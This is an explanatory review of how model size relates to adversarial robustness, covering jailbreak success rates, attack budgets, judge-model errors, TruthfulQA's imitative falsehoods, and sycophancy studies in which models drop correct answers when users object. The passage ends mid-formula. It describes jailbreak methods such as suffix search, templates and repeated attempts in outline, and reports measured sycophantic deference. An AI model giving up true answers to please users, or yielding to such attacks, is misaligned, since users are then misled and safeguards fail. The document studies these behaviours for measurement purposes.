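# How Model Scale Affects the Adversarial Robustness of Factual Answers and of Safety Behavior

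## What counts as a robust answer and a robust refusal

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning system keeps behaving correctly when someone changes its input to make it fail. In large language models, researchers study it in two behaviors, giving true answers and refusing harmful requests. Larger models contain more factual knowledge, but researchers disagree about whether they are also better at maintaining correct answers and refusals under attack, partly because studies measure robustness differently.

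Suppose a model answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, and declines when asked for help making a dangerous substance. A user overturns the answer by getting the model to say Sydney, or anything else false. The user might object that Canberra is wrong, cite an invented expert, or build a false premise into the question. An attacker overturns the refusal by getting the model to provide the help. The attacker might disguise the request, add text found through automated search, or ask many times.

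Factual robustness is how reliably a model that answers a question correctly keeps doing so when someone changes the input to make it change its answer. Safety robustness is how reliably a model that refuses a harmful request keeps refusing when someone changes the input to make it comply. An input that makes a safety-trained model comply with such a request is a jailbreak.

Models mostly learn to answer and to refuse at different stages of development. They acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Safety training is a shorter, later stage in which developers use examples and ratings of good behavior to teach a model, among other things, which requests to decline. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people decide what counts as harmful, whereas what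 counts as known depends on the model. A larger model therefore has more correct answers to lose, but it should refuse about the same requests.

### Attack success rate and attack budget

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers or refusals that an attack overturns within a stated budget. The attack budget limits the attacker's attempts, computation, conversation turns or access to the model's internals.

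An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other resists nine attempts before complying on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, but if only one is allowed, it is 100% for the first and 0% for the second. In classical computer security, the effort an adversary needs to break a system is called the work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes an equivalent for language models, measured in floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

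Measuring an attack by the computation it uses can exaggerate the robustness of larger models. Each pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token (word fragment) it processes. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues on the Qwen2.5 family, an attack that searches for a damaging suffix needed about 20 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests at 0.5 billion parameters, and about 400 trillion at 7 billion. This is a twentyfold rise, but the larger model has fourteen times as many parameters, so each step of the search would have taken about fourteen times as much computation even if the model were no harder to attack. Measured by steps instead, the improvement is real but much less dramatic: after ten steps, the attack's success rate was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one.

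Published comparisons often give attack methods unequal budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that using the same datasets and graders does not equalize attack resources, because many evaluations keep each method's original search settings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, while the second was scored on a single response. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, so these percentages do not show which method is better.

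### Counting only what the model got right beforehand

The definition above leaves out questions the model answered wrongly, and requests it granted, before any attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that if a model fails on an attacked item it never got right, nobody can tell whether it lacks robustness or just ability. A model "cannot abandon an answer it never held," as Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) write in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*.

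The correction can be large. Howe and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused about 56% of harmful requests before any attack, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused about 98%. If success is counted over all requests, an attack that had no effect would appear to succeed about 44% of the time against the small model and about 2% of the time against the large one.

Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly can reverse a ranking. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that some source, such as a subject expert or a student, had picked a particular wrong option. GPT-5.4 chose that option in 21.4% of its valid responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20.8%, which made Claude look very slightly more robust. Among questions that each model had first answered correctly without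 the claim, the rates were 10.1% for GPT-5.4 and 14.2% for Claude, because much of GPT-5.4's apparent deference had been ordinary error.

One correct answer is still weak evidence of knowledge, especially in multiple choice, where lucky guesses count as correct and are presumably easy to overturn. Ravikiran and Vohra also did not report how often an irrelevant filler sentence moved models to the same wrong option, so their smallest rates have no measured noise floor. Yang and colleagues use a stricter entry test, sampling several answers to a question and treating it as known only if the share of correct ones reaches a threshold. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a comparable test for false facts that researchers had implanted. They counted a fact as held under pressure only if the model still asserted it after the user asked whether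 it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

### The same attack, three headlines

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 factual questions. The small model answers 500 correctly, and an attack overturns 200 of those answers. The large model answers 900 correctly, and the same attack overturns 270 of them.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 500 | 900 |
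| Overturned by the attack | 200 | 270 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Still correct under attack | 300 (30%) | 630 (63%) |

The same results support three correct claims about the larger model. It resists attacks better, since the attack success rate fell from 40% to 30%. It also produces more falsehoods for attackers, who overturned 70 more correct answers than with the smaller model. And its reliability under attack, which reflects the answers users end up with, more than doubled. These claims concern different questions, and only the attack success rate measures robustness as defined here.

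The figures fit together in a simple formula. If *a* is the share of questions the model gets right before the attack and *s* is the attack success rate, then

share still correct under attack = *a* × (1 − *s*)

For the small model this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and for the large one 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the large model had lost answers at the small model's rate, it would still have scored 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. So 24 of the 33 points of improvement would have come from extra knowledge, without any gain in resistance.

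One research program has switched from one of these figures to the other. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) defined robustness as the proportion of the attacked dataset that a model still classifies correctly, which is the bottom row of the table. In their 2025 paper, they defined the attack success rate over only the items that the model initially classified correctly. The two definitions give similar trends when small and large models start out about equally accurate, as in spotting spam, but the results can differ widely on hard factual questions.

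Even the conditional rate can mislead, because it covers a different set of answers for each model. Suppose the large model knows everything the small one knows plus 400 further facts. Its 270 losses might consist of 100 of the 500 shared facts and 170 of the other 400. It would then lose 20% of the shared facts, half the small model's rate, and 42.5% of the others. Or it might lose 200 of the shared facts and 70 of the others, in which case it loses shared facts at the same rate as the small model. Both cases give an overall rate of 30%. To tell them apart, a study has to report results separately for the items that both models initially got right. The same applies to refusals, though among models that refuse nearly everything when asked plainly, the two sets are almost identical and the problem mostly disappears.

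### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is performance on typical inputs. Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging input that an attacker can find within a budget. For *N* questions, let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the set of allowed versions of question *i* (the original wording and every permitted change to it), and let *r(x)* be 1 if the model answers version *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

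average-case accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [mean of *r(x)* over all *x* in *C<sub>i</sub>*]

worst-case accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [minimum of *r(x)* over all *x* in *C<sub>i</sub>*]

The minimum is 1 only when the model is right on every version. A model that gets nine out of ten versions of every question right has an average-case accuracy of 90% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. The formulas are the same for refusals, with *r(x)* equal to 1 when the model refuses. A real attacker can usually choose among more changes than anyone could test, so a measured worst case may overstate robustness, because a stronger search might find a failure that the first one missed.

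*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy over sets of paraphrases checked for identical meaning. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points when the wording changed. Results on individual questions were much less stable. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 16.9% on a benchmark of common misconceptions with the original wording, and also 16.9% when each question was scored by the model's most frequent result across paraphrases. Yet the two methods gave different results on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. The share of questions answered correctly under every paraphrase was consistently below ordinary accuracy. The paraphrases were natural rewordings, not designed to cause errors, so this is a mild worst case.

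Average and worst-case performance can also appear to improve at different rates as models grow. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models everyday requests in eleven phrasings each and had a GPT-4 model compare the responses with its own. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average win rate rose from 19.5% to 29.2%. The win rate on the worst phrasing rose from 5.4% to 9.4%, with a dip at the middle size. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling improves ability without improving robustness. That is fair in percentage points, since the average gained more than twice as much, but the worst case grew more in proportion, by nearly three quarters compared with half for the average. The test also measured general helpfulness, not whether a model keeps a correct answer.

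The common comparison between a model's high score on ordinary factual questions and its high failure rate under jailbreak attack can't show that knowledge is more robust than safety, because both the behavior and the test differ. Without an attack, refusal rates can also be high. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mentioned above refused about 98% of plainly worded harmful requests. Factual accuracy can also drop sharply on harder tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots answered between 88% and 96% of well-formed news questions correctly, but that accuracy collapsed for all four when the questions contained a subtle planted error. A fair comparison would attack both behaviors with budgets of similar size and count only items the model handled correctly before the attack.

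### Grading answers and refusals

Factual answers are easier to grade than refusals. The question about Australia has one accepted answer, and a program can search the response for it. Refusals have no such fixed answer, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that no exhaustive list of phrases can define a jailbreak, because success depends on the meaning of the whole response. Most studies therefore use a judge model, a second language model that classifies whether the response complies with the request. In that work, three expert annotators labeled 100 prompt-response pairs and agreed 95% of the time, and the best judge model reached 88% agreement.

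Judges do worse on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with 6,642 human labels on responses produced under attack and found accuracy only slightly above chance. This understates the judges' accuracy in everyday use, because the sample contained only responses that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. But reported success rates count those flagged responses, so published rates can still be too high. The problem is greatest for attacks that generate many responses and stop at the first one the judge flags.

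Errors of this kind can create differences between models that do not exist. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected reported rate as

reported rate = *TPR* × α + *FPR* × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *FPR* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. They describe two systems that are each broken 50% of the time, with a judge that is right in 80% of cases on both. One system shows a rate of 46% and the other 60%. Those numbers imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, against 90% and 30% on the other. If large and small models fail in different styles, a trend with size could come partly from the judge.

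Factual answers are also somewhat hard to score. A search for the word "Canberra" would count a response as correct even if it mentioned Canberra but gave Sydney as its final answer. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used a judge model to identify each response's final answer. On 200 sampled conversations, the judge agreed with a human annotator 81% of the time, and its most common mistake was marking a correct answer as wrong.

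Both behaviors also have intermediate outcomes. Under pressure, a model may withdraw "Canberra" without naming another city, and Aamir and Bin Adil count this separately from a switch to a wrong answer. Ravikiran and Vohra use a narrower measure, counting only a switch to the specific wrong option in the prompt. For refusals, the human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated scores of 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. Unlike graders of factual answers, they ignored accuracy and judged only willingness to comply, so dangerous instructions could count as a successful attack even if they would never work.

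### What scale refers to

Scale in the strict sense means model size or training compute. Size is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of text. Models of similar size can therefore differ widely in training compute. Howe and colleagues used Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens, sixty times as much.

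General capability, usually measured by benchmark scores, is separate from model size. On the misconceptions benchmark used by Faghih and colleagues, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 28.8%, while a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 47.4%. Reasoning length, the amount of intermediate text a model writes before it answers, is also separate from size, since a user can often change it without changing the model. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 sizes with and without long reasoning, and found that larger size and longer reasoning were each associated with more consistent answers.

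Release date is the least informative axis, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data, training methods and safety measures. Safety training alone can change results a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of Tulu 3, all with 8 billion parameters, using ten attempts with ready-made jailbreak templates. The version that had only been pretrained complied with every request. Compliance fell to 50% after training on example conversations, then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers and to 90% after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. These rates include requests that a version would have granted without any attack, which matters most for the pretrained one. Even so, the last two stages removed most of the protection gained from the example conversations, and a study that compared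 only finished models of different sizes could easily have attributed such a change to scale.

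## Whether larger models repeat common misconceptions more

Larger models might be worse at giving true answers because pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, which contains mistakes. A model that predicts the text better should also reproduce the mistakes better. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model's training text makes likely.

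Some false answers occur because a model has not learned a task well enough. When Lin and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for 1,241 × 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training should make such errors rarer. Other false answers repeat claims that are common in text, such as the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, a mid-sized one said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest predicted the bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse on questions about misconceptions in general, a trend they called inverse scaling.

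### The TruthfulQA results

TruthfulQA tests the prediction that larger models repeat common misconceptions more, using 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing these on the model.

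Graders marked an answer as true if it avoided stating a falsehood, so "I have no comment" and irrelevant but true statements both counted as true. They judged separately whether the answer was informative. The largest GPT-J model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 26.8% of the questions truthfully, while a model from the same family about 50 times smaller did so for 43.6%. A human participant scored 94%.

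| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 22% |
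| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 28% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that when a model gave any real information, it was right about a fifth of the time at almost every size. The small models scored higher mainly because they more often said nothing useful, not because they gave correct information more often. Users of the largest GPT-3 would still have seen more falsehoods, since 79% of its answers were both informative and false, compared with 59% for the smallest.

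Non-answers cannot fully explain why larger models scored lower. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version that compared the probability a model gave to the true reference answers with the probability it gave to the false ones. A model cannot decline to answer in this format, and GPT-J still scored 12% lower than the smallest model in its family. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

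### Checking that the failures were imitative

Choosing questions because one model gets them wrong can create a false trend. Suppose a large and a small model each answer half of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the 500 questions that the large model got wrong, the large model scores zero on them, while the small model still gets about 250 right. The large model then looks much worse, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

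The 380 unfiltered questions give a partial check on whether the filtering caused GPT-3's decline. On these, GPT-3's average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, with a low of 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters. On the filtered questions, the fall works out to roughly 0.29 to 0.14. So the filtering exaggerated the decline but did not create all of it. GPT-J, which was not used in the selection, also did worse than its smallest relative on the unfiltered questions, scoring 0.29 against 0.38. Some selection remains, though, because the people who wrote the unfiltered questions had just learned what fooled GPT-3.

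Lin and colleagues ran two further checks on whether odd wording explained the larger models' worse performance. First, they changed one to three words in each question to make control questions, which kept the form but removed the misconception. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. On the controls, truthfulness rose with size in every model family. Second, they paraphrased the original questions, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models still did worse than smaller ones. When asked in two different ways about a lemming jumping off a cliff, GPT-3 said both times that the others would follow.

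These checks make it unlikely that the syntax of the questions caused the errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are weaker evidence against the possibility that the models misunderstood the questions, but imitation is the simplest explanation for why the same popular errors kept appearing.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) later adopted the same explanation in *Inverse Scaling*. They had run a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. They sorted the winners and earlier findings by likely cause. They placed TruthfulQA under "unwanted imitation", together with toxic language and social bias, based on existing results and without running new tests. Only one winning task had the same suspected cause. In that task, models had to judge a form of logical argument that people often get wrong. Small models scored near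 100% and large ones near 0%, but the correct answer was always "Yes", so a preference for one word could have produced much of the pattern.

### How the trend changed

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, reported the first clear exception within months. It notes that the inverse trend appeared in several model families that Lin and colleagues had tested, but DeepMind's own models did not reproduce it. The table gives the DeepMind models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test with one correct option per question, where random guessing would score 22.6%.

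| Setup | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' prompt, options not shown | 22.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | 20.4% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| The same, with ten worked examples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% |

Accuracy was highest for the largest model in every setup, but without examples the gains were small and the scores stayed close to chance. The only large gain came with ten worked examples, which were TruthfulQA questions and so revealed the kind of trap used in the test. Lin and colleagues had designed the test for use without examples, and suspected that including them would overstate a model's truthfulness in real use. The DeepMind researchers suggested that more representative training text explained the upward trend, and that GPT-3 did badly because the questions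 had been chosen adversarially against it.

Results from Anthropic separate the effects of size and later training more cleanly. Lin and colleagues report that Anthropic's plain model showed the original inverse trend. Anthropic also trained a version to behave as if its prompt always encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers, and this version's scores rose again with size among the larger models. InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, showed a similar recovery. The improvement was slow, and a simple extrapolation suggested that an InstructGPT model would need 10<sup>20</sup> parameters to reach 48%, compared with 95% for people.

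A prompt can also raise the score without any training, although much of the gain may come from the model declining to answer. Lin and colleagues prompted the largest GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Its share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, because the model declined to answer many more questions.

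More recent evidence suggests that the inverse trend was mostly limited to certain models and training methods. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared public benchmark scores for 63 pretrained-only models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell almost in step as scores on a commonsense reasoning test rose. In most families, the two scores began to rise together above a certain size, which ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Qwen3 and Phi, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, showed no decline at any size. Across 34 leading models from ten laboratories, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness scores was +0.72.

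The exact turning points are uncertain. Amin estimates Pythia's at 3.5 billion parameters, but the uncertainty range extends to 13.4 billion, beyond the largest Pythia model, and the Falcon estimate rests on three models. Amin also acknowledges that model generations differ in more than data curation. The variation between families is a more useful finding. GPT-3's score was still falling at 175 billion parameters, while Gopher's was rising from 1.4 billion, so no single size marks the point where imitation stops lowering scores.

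In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin released a two-option version of the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human score on this version. These scores show that today's large models can avoid these errors, but not that size is the reason, because the models also differ from older ones in training methods.

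McKenzie and colleagues were cautious about predicting whether trends caused by imitation would reverse, since larger models might learn when to set aside common text or might follow it more closely. On their own imitation task, GPT-4 reached near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy can still fall with scale on related tests. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that when the prompt contains misleading examples, larger Qwen3 base models stuck to reality slightly less often, with the rate falling from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion.

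### Faults in the benchmark

Part of the improvement on TruthfulQA since 2021 may come from leaked test items. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, where they could have entered training data. McKenzie and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorize more of their training text, so leaked answers could help them most and make scores rise with model size even if judgment doesn't improve. Leakage cannot easily explain Gopher's results, since DeepMind assembled Gopher's training text about a year before the benchmark appeared. *BenchMarker* also found that removing leaked items did not change how models ranked.

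The multiple-choice versions have a second weakness. Many wrong options in the original were paraphrases of one another, so a model that saw all the options together could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues responded with the two-option version, which pairs the correct answer with the best incorrect one.

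That version also has shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most. *Judging by the Cover* reports an opening "no" or similar word in 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. In earlier work, a language model trained to choose from the answers alone reached 83%.

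Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues, which left 476 of 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen open models kept broadly the same ranking on the smaller set (a correlation of 0.915 with the full one). The cues therefore make absolute scores hard to trust, but they do not seem to have determined which models scored higher, at least among these fourteen fairly small models.

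Some answers in the key are also open to dispute. Before clarifying 43 questions, Lin and colleagues estimated that people who read their instructions would disagree with 2% to 6% of the gradings. In a popular 100-question subset, Namjoo and colleagues found four questions whose answers depended on the date. These errors are too small to have produced GPT-J's 17-point drop. They matter much more for current models, because two models scoring in the nineties may differ by less than the error in the key.

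### A fixed test and an adaptive attacker

TruthfulQA does not measure factual robustness as defined earlier, because the model answers each question only once and so has no earlier correct answer to abandon. A false response could mean that the model never learned the correct answer, or that it learned the answer but gave the popular misconception instead.

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues placed text imitating a conspiracy theorist before each question, and the largest GPT-3's share of true and informative answers fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. The model therefore lost at least 40% of its original true and informative answers, and more if the new prompt improved some of its other answers. They ran this experiment only on the largest size, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with scale.

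TruthfulQA was also adversarial in another sense, because its questions were written to make GPT-3 fail. For every later model it is a static test, with questions fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive test chooses its questions in response to the behavior of the model being tested. An attacker could also reword the published questions, so a static score is only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy defined earlier. The gap between this score and worst-case accuracy can also change with model size. A large model might answer every published question correctly and still fail a reworded version of each, so a rising TruthfulQA score does not establish that robustness is rising.

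Namjoo and colleagues found that rebuilding the items can substantially change the results. They created 131 new pairs on misconceptions similar to those in TruthfulQA, giving the false answers the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones. They trained truth classifiers on TruthfulQA using the internal representations of nine language models. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% on the new pairs, the lowest at 26.7%, though all nine had scored above 50% on ordinary factual pairs. After training on the cleaned questions, only two scored below 50%. These scores are for classifiers built on top of the models, so they do not show that the models themselves would give false answers. The experiment also did not test what happens when someone argues with a model after it answers, which Lin and colleagues list among the situations TruthfulQA does not cover.

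## Giving up a correct answer when the user objects

Several tests check for sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. Unlike TruthfulQA, these tests include a user who disagrees. The user either states a wrong opinion along with the question or objects after the model answers.

Many of these studies report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change, which can mix three behaviors. A model may echo the user's opinion on a question with no right answer, such as a political one. It may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or replace a wrong answer with a correct one, which helps the user. Only the loss of correct answers is a failure of factual robustness, and the three behaviors may change differently as models grow.

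### Early results

The claim that larger models are more sycophantic is based largely on opinion questions. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, along with a user's view. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% to the 540-billion one. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, raised agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model. The questions had no correct answers, so these figures don't show that larger models gave up correct answers more often. Wei and colleagues also suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

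The same researchers then tested the models on 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to switch to agreeing with it.

In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models completed seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. The 46% is an average over five wordings of the challenge, two of which cited a teacher or the user's doctorate, although *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes it as the effect of a bare "are you sure?" The bare question changed 27.3% of answers, and putting "I don't think so" in front of it raised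 the figure to 57.3%.

Laban and colleagues also found that models changed 24.8% of correct first answers and 36.4% of wrong ones after the bare question. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one. Accuracy still fell because the models started with more correct answers than wrong ones, and because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

A combined sycophancy rate can greatly overstate how often models give up correct answers. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical questions, recorded sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases, but according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), models went from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

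### Size and resistance to wrong opinions

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these outcomes by asking 14 open models 42,608 short factual questions, each without a user opinion, with a correct one, and with a wrong one. They phrased the opinions in 21 ways, varying, for example, how sure the user sounded and who held the opinion.

Two of their measures describe what happens when the opinion is wrong. Let *C* stand for a correct answer and *I* for an incorrect one. The first letter of each pair is the model's answer to the question alone, and the second is its answer when the user adds a wrong opinion. *CI* is then the number of correct answers that the model gave up. The measures are

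sycophancy rate = *CI* / (*CC* + *CI*)

self-correction rate = *IC* / (*IC* + *II*)

The sycophancy rate is the attack success rate for an attacker who may add one fixed statement. It fell as models grew, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then leveled off. The self-correction rate showed no consistent trend with size. Averaged over models and topics, the sycophancy rate was 19.5% and the self-correction rate was 9.6%. Even when the user stated the correct answer, models changed 4.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones, so some of the measured sycophancy is probably instability under any change of wording.

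The flat self-correction rate is weaker evidence than the falling sycophancy rate. A model counted as correcting itself only if it found the right answer while the user was suggesting a wrong one. Larger models also make fewer errors, and their remaining errors are likely to be on harder questions. Seo and colleagues also told models to reply with only a word or phrase, which left no room to work through the question again. When the user supplied the correct answer, larger models in most families accepted it more often than smaller ones.

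Some framings lowered accuracy much more than others. Presenting the wrong opinion as one that "we" hold, and asking what "we" think, cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing the opinion to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" version may change the task, since a model could take it as a request to continue a given scenario. Whether users claimed expertise of their own made almost no difference. A few flips may also be grading artifacts. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models abandoned the expected label in 84% of responses, but "snake", "reptile" and "viper" are all defensible answers.

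Larger models might hold on better because they favor the true answer more strongly to begin with, or because pressure moves them less. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured both in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. For a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, they define the model's preference for the truth as

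*S* = log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*b*)

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. A model flips when *S* is positive without pressure and negative with it. Suppose one model gives the true answer 90% and the false one 10%, so that *S* is about 2.2, and another gives them 70% and 30%, so that *S* is about 0.85. Pressure that lowers *S* by 1.5 leaves the first model favoring the truth by 67% to 33%, but moves the second to 34% against 66%. Both models are equally sensitive to pressure, yet only the second gives up its answer.

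In instruction-tuned models, the median preference for the truth rose by 7.68 on this scale between the smallest and largest models of a family, and the median shift under pressure became 1.44 less harmful. Flip rates fell with size even on questions where the models had similar relative confidence. In models with only pretraining, the preference for the truth rose by 2.88, but sensitivity to pressure grew slightly, and flip rates showed no clear trend. Later training therefore seems to matter for turning extra knowledge into resistance to pressure. However, instruction tuning did not reliably help small models. It made the model less robust in 6 of 23 matched pairs, and five of those six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

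De Marez and colleagues also compared each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that hurt it most. Size, including its interaction with instruction tuning, was the strongest predictor of these highest flip rates. The worst case defined earlier is more severe, because an attacker could choose a different kind of pressure for each question. Citing an expert was the most damaging overall, with a flip rate of 55%, compared with 21% for citing a majority opinion. Statements that described the user or offered a reward without endorsing an answer had a flip rate below 1%, so the flips were caused by the suggestion of a wrong answer.

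### Flips, recoveries and accuracy

Aamir and Bin Adil asked models 568 trivia questions and then objected to the answers. They used four kinds of objection (simple disagreement, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal and a claim about what other people think), each in five wordings. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that became correct.

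| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Flip rate ÷ recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
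| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio of the flip rate to the recovery rate fell steadily with model size in both families, reaching about 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before collecting the data, Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that the flip rate would exceed the recovery rate at every size.

A model with a ratio near 1 can still give up many correct answers when the user objects. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave up almost a third of its correct answers, hardly fewer than the 1-billion version. Its ratio improved because its recovery rate more than tripled. Qwen's flip rate halved between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but it was only 17.9% in the smallest model. The ratio therefore makes the gain in factual robustness look larger and more regular than it was.

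Nor does a ratio of 1 mean that objections leave accuracy unchanged. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

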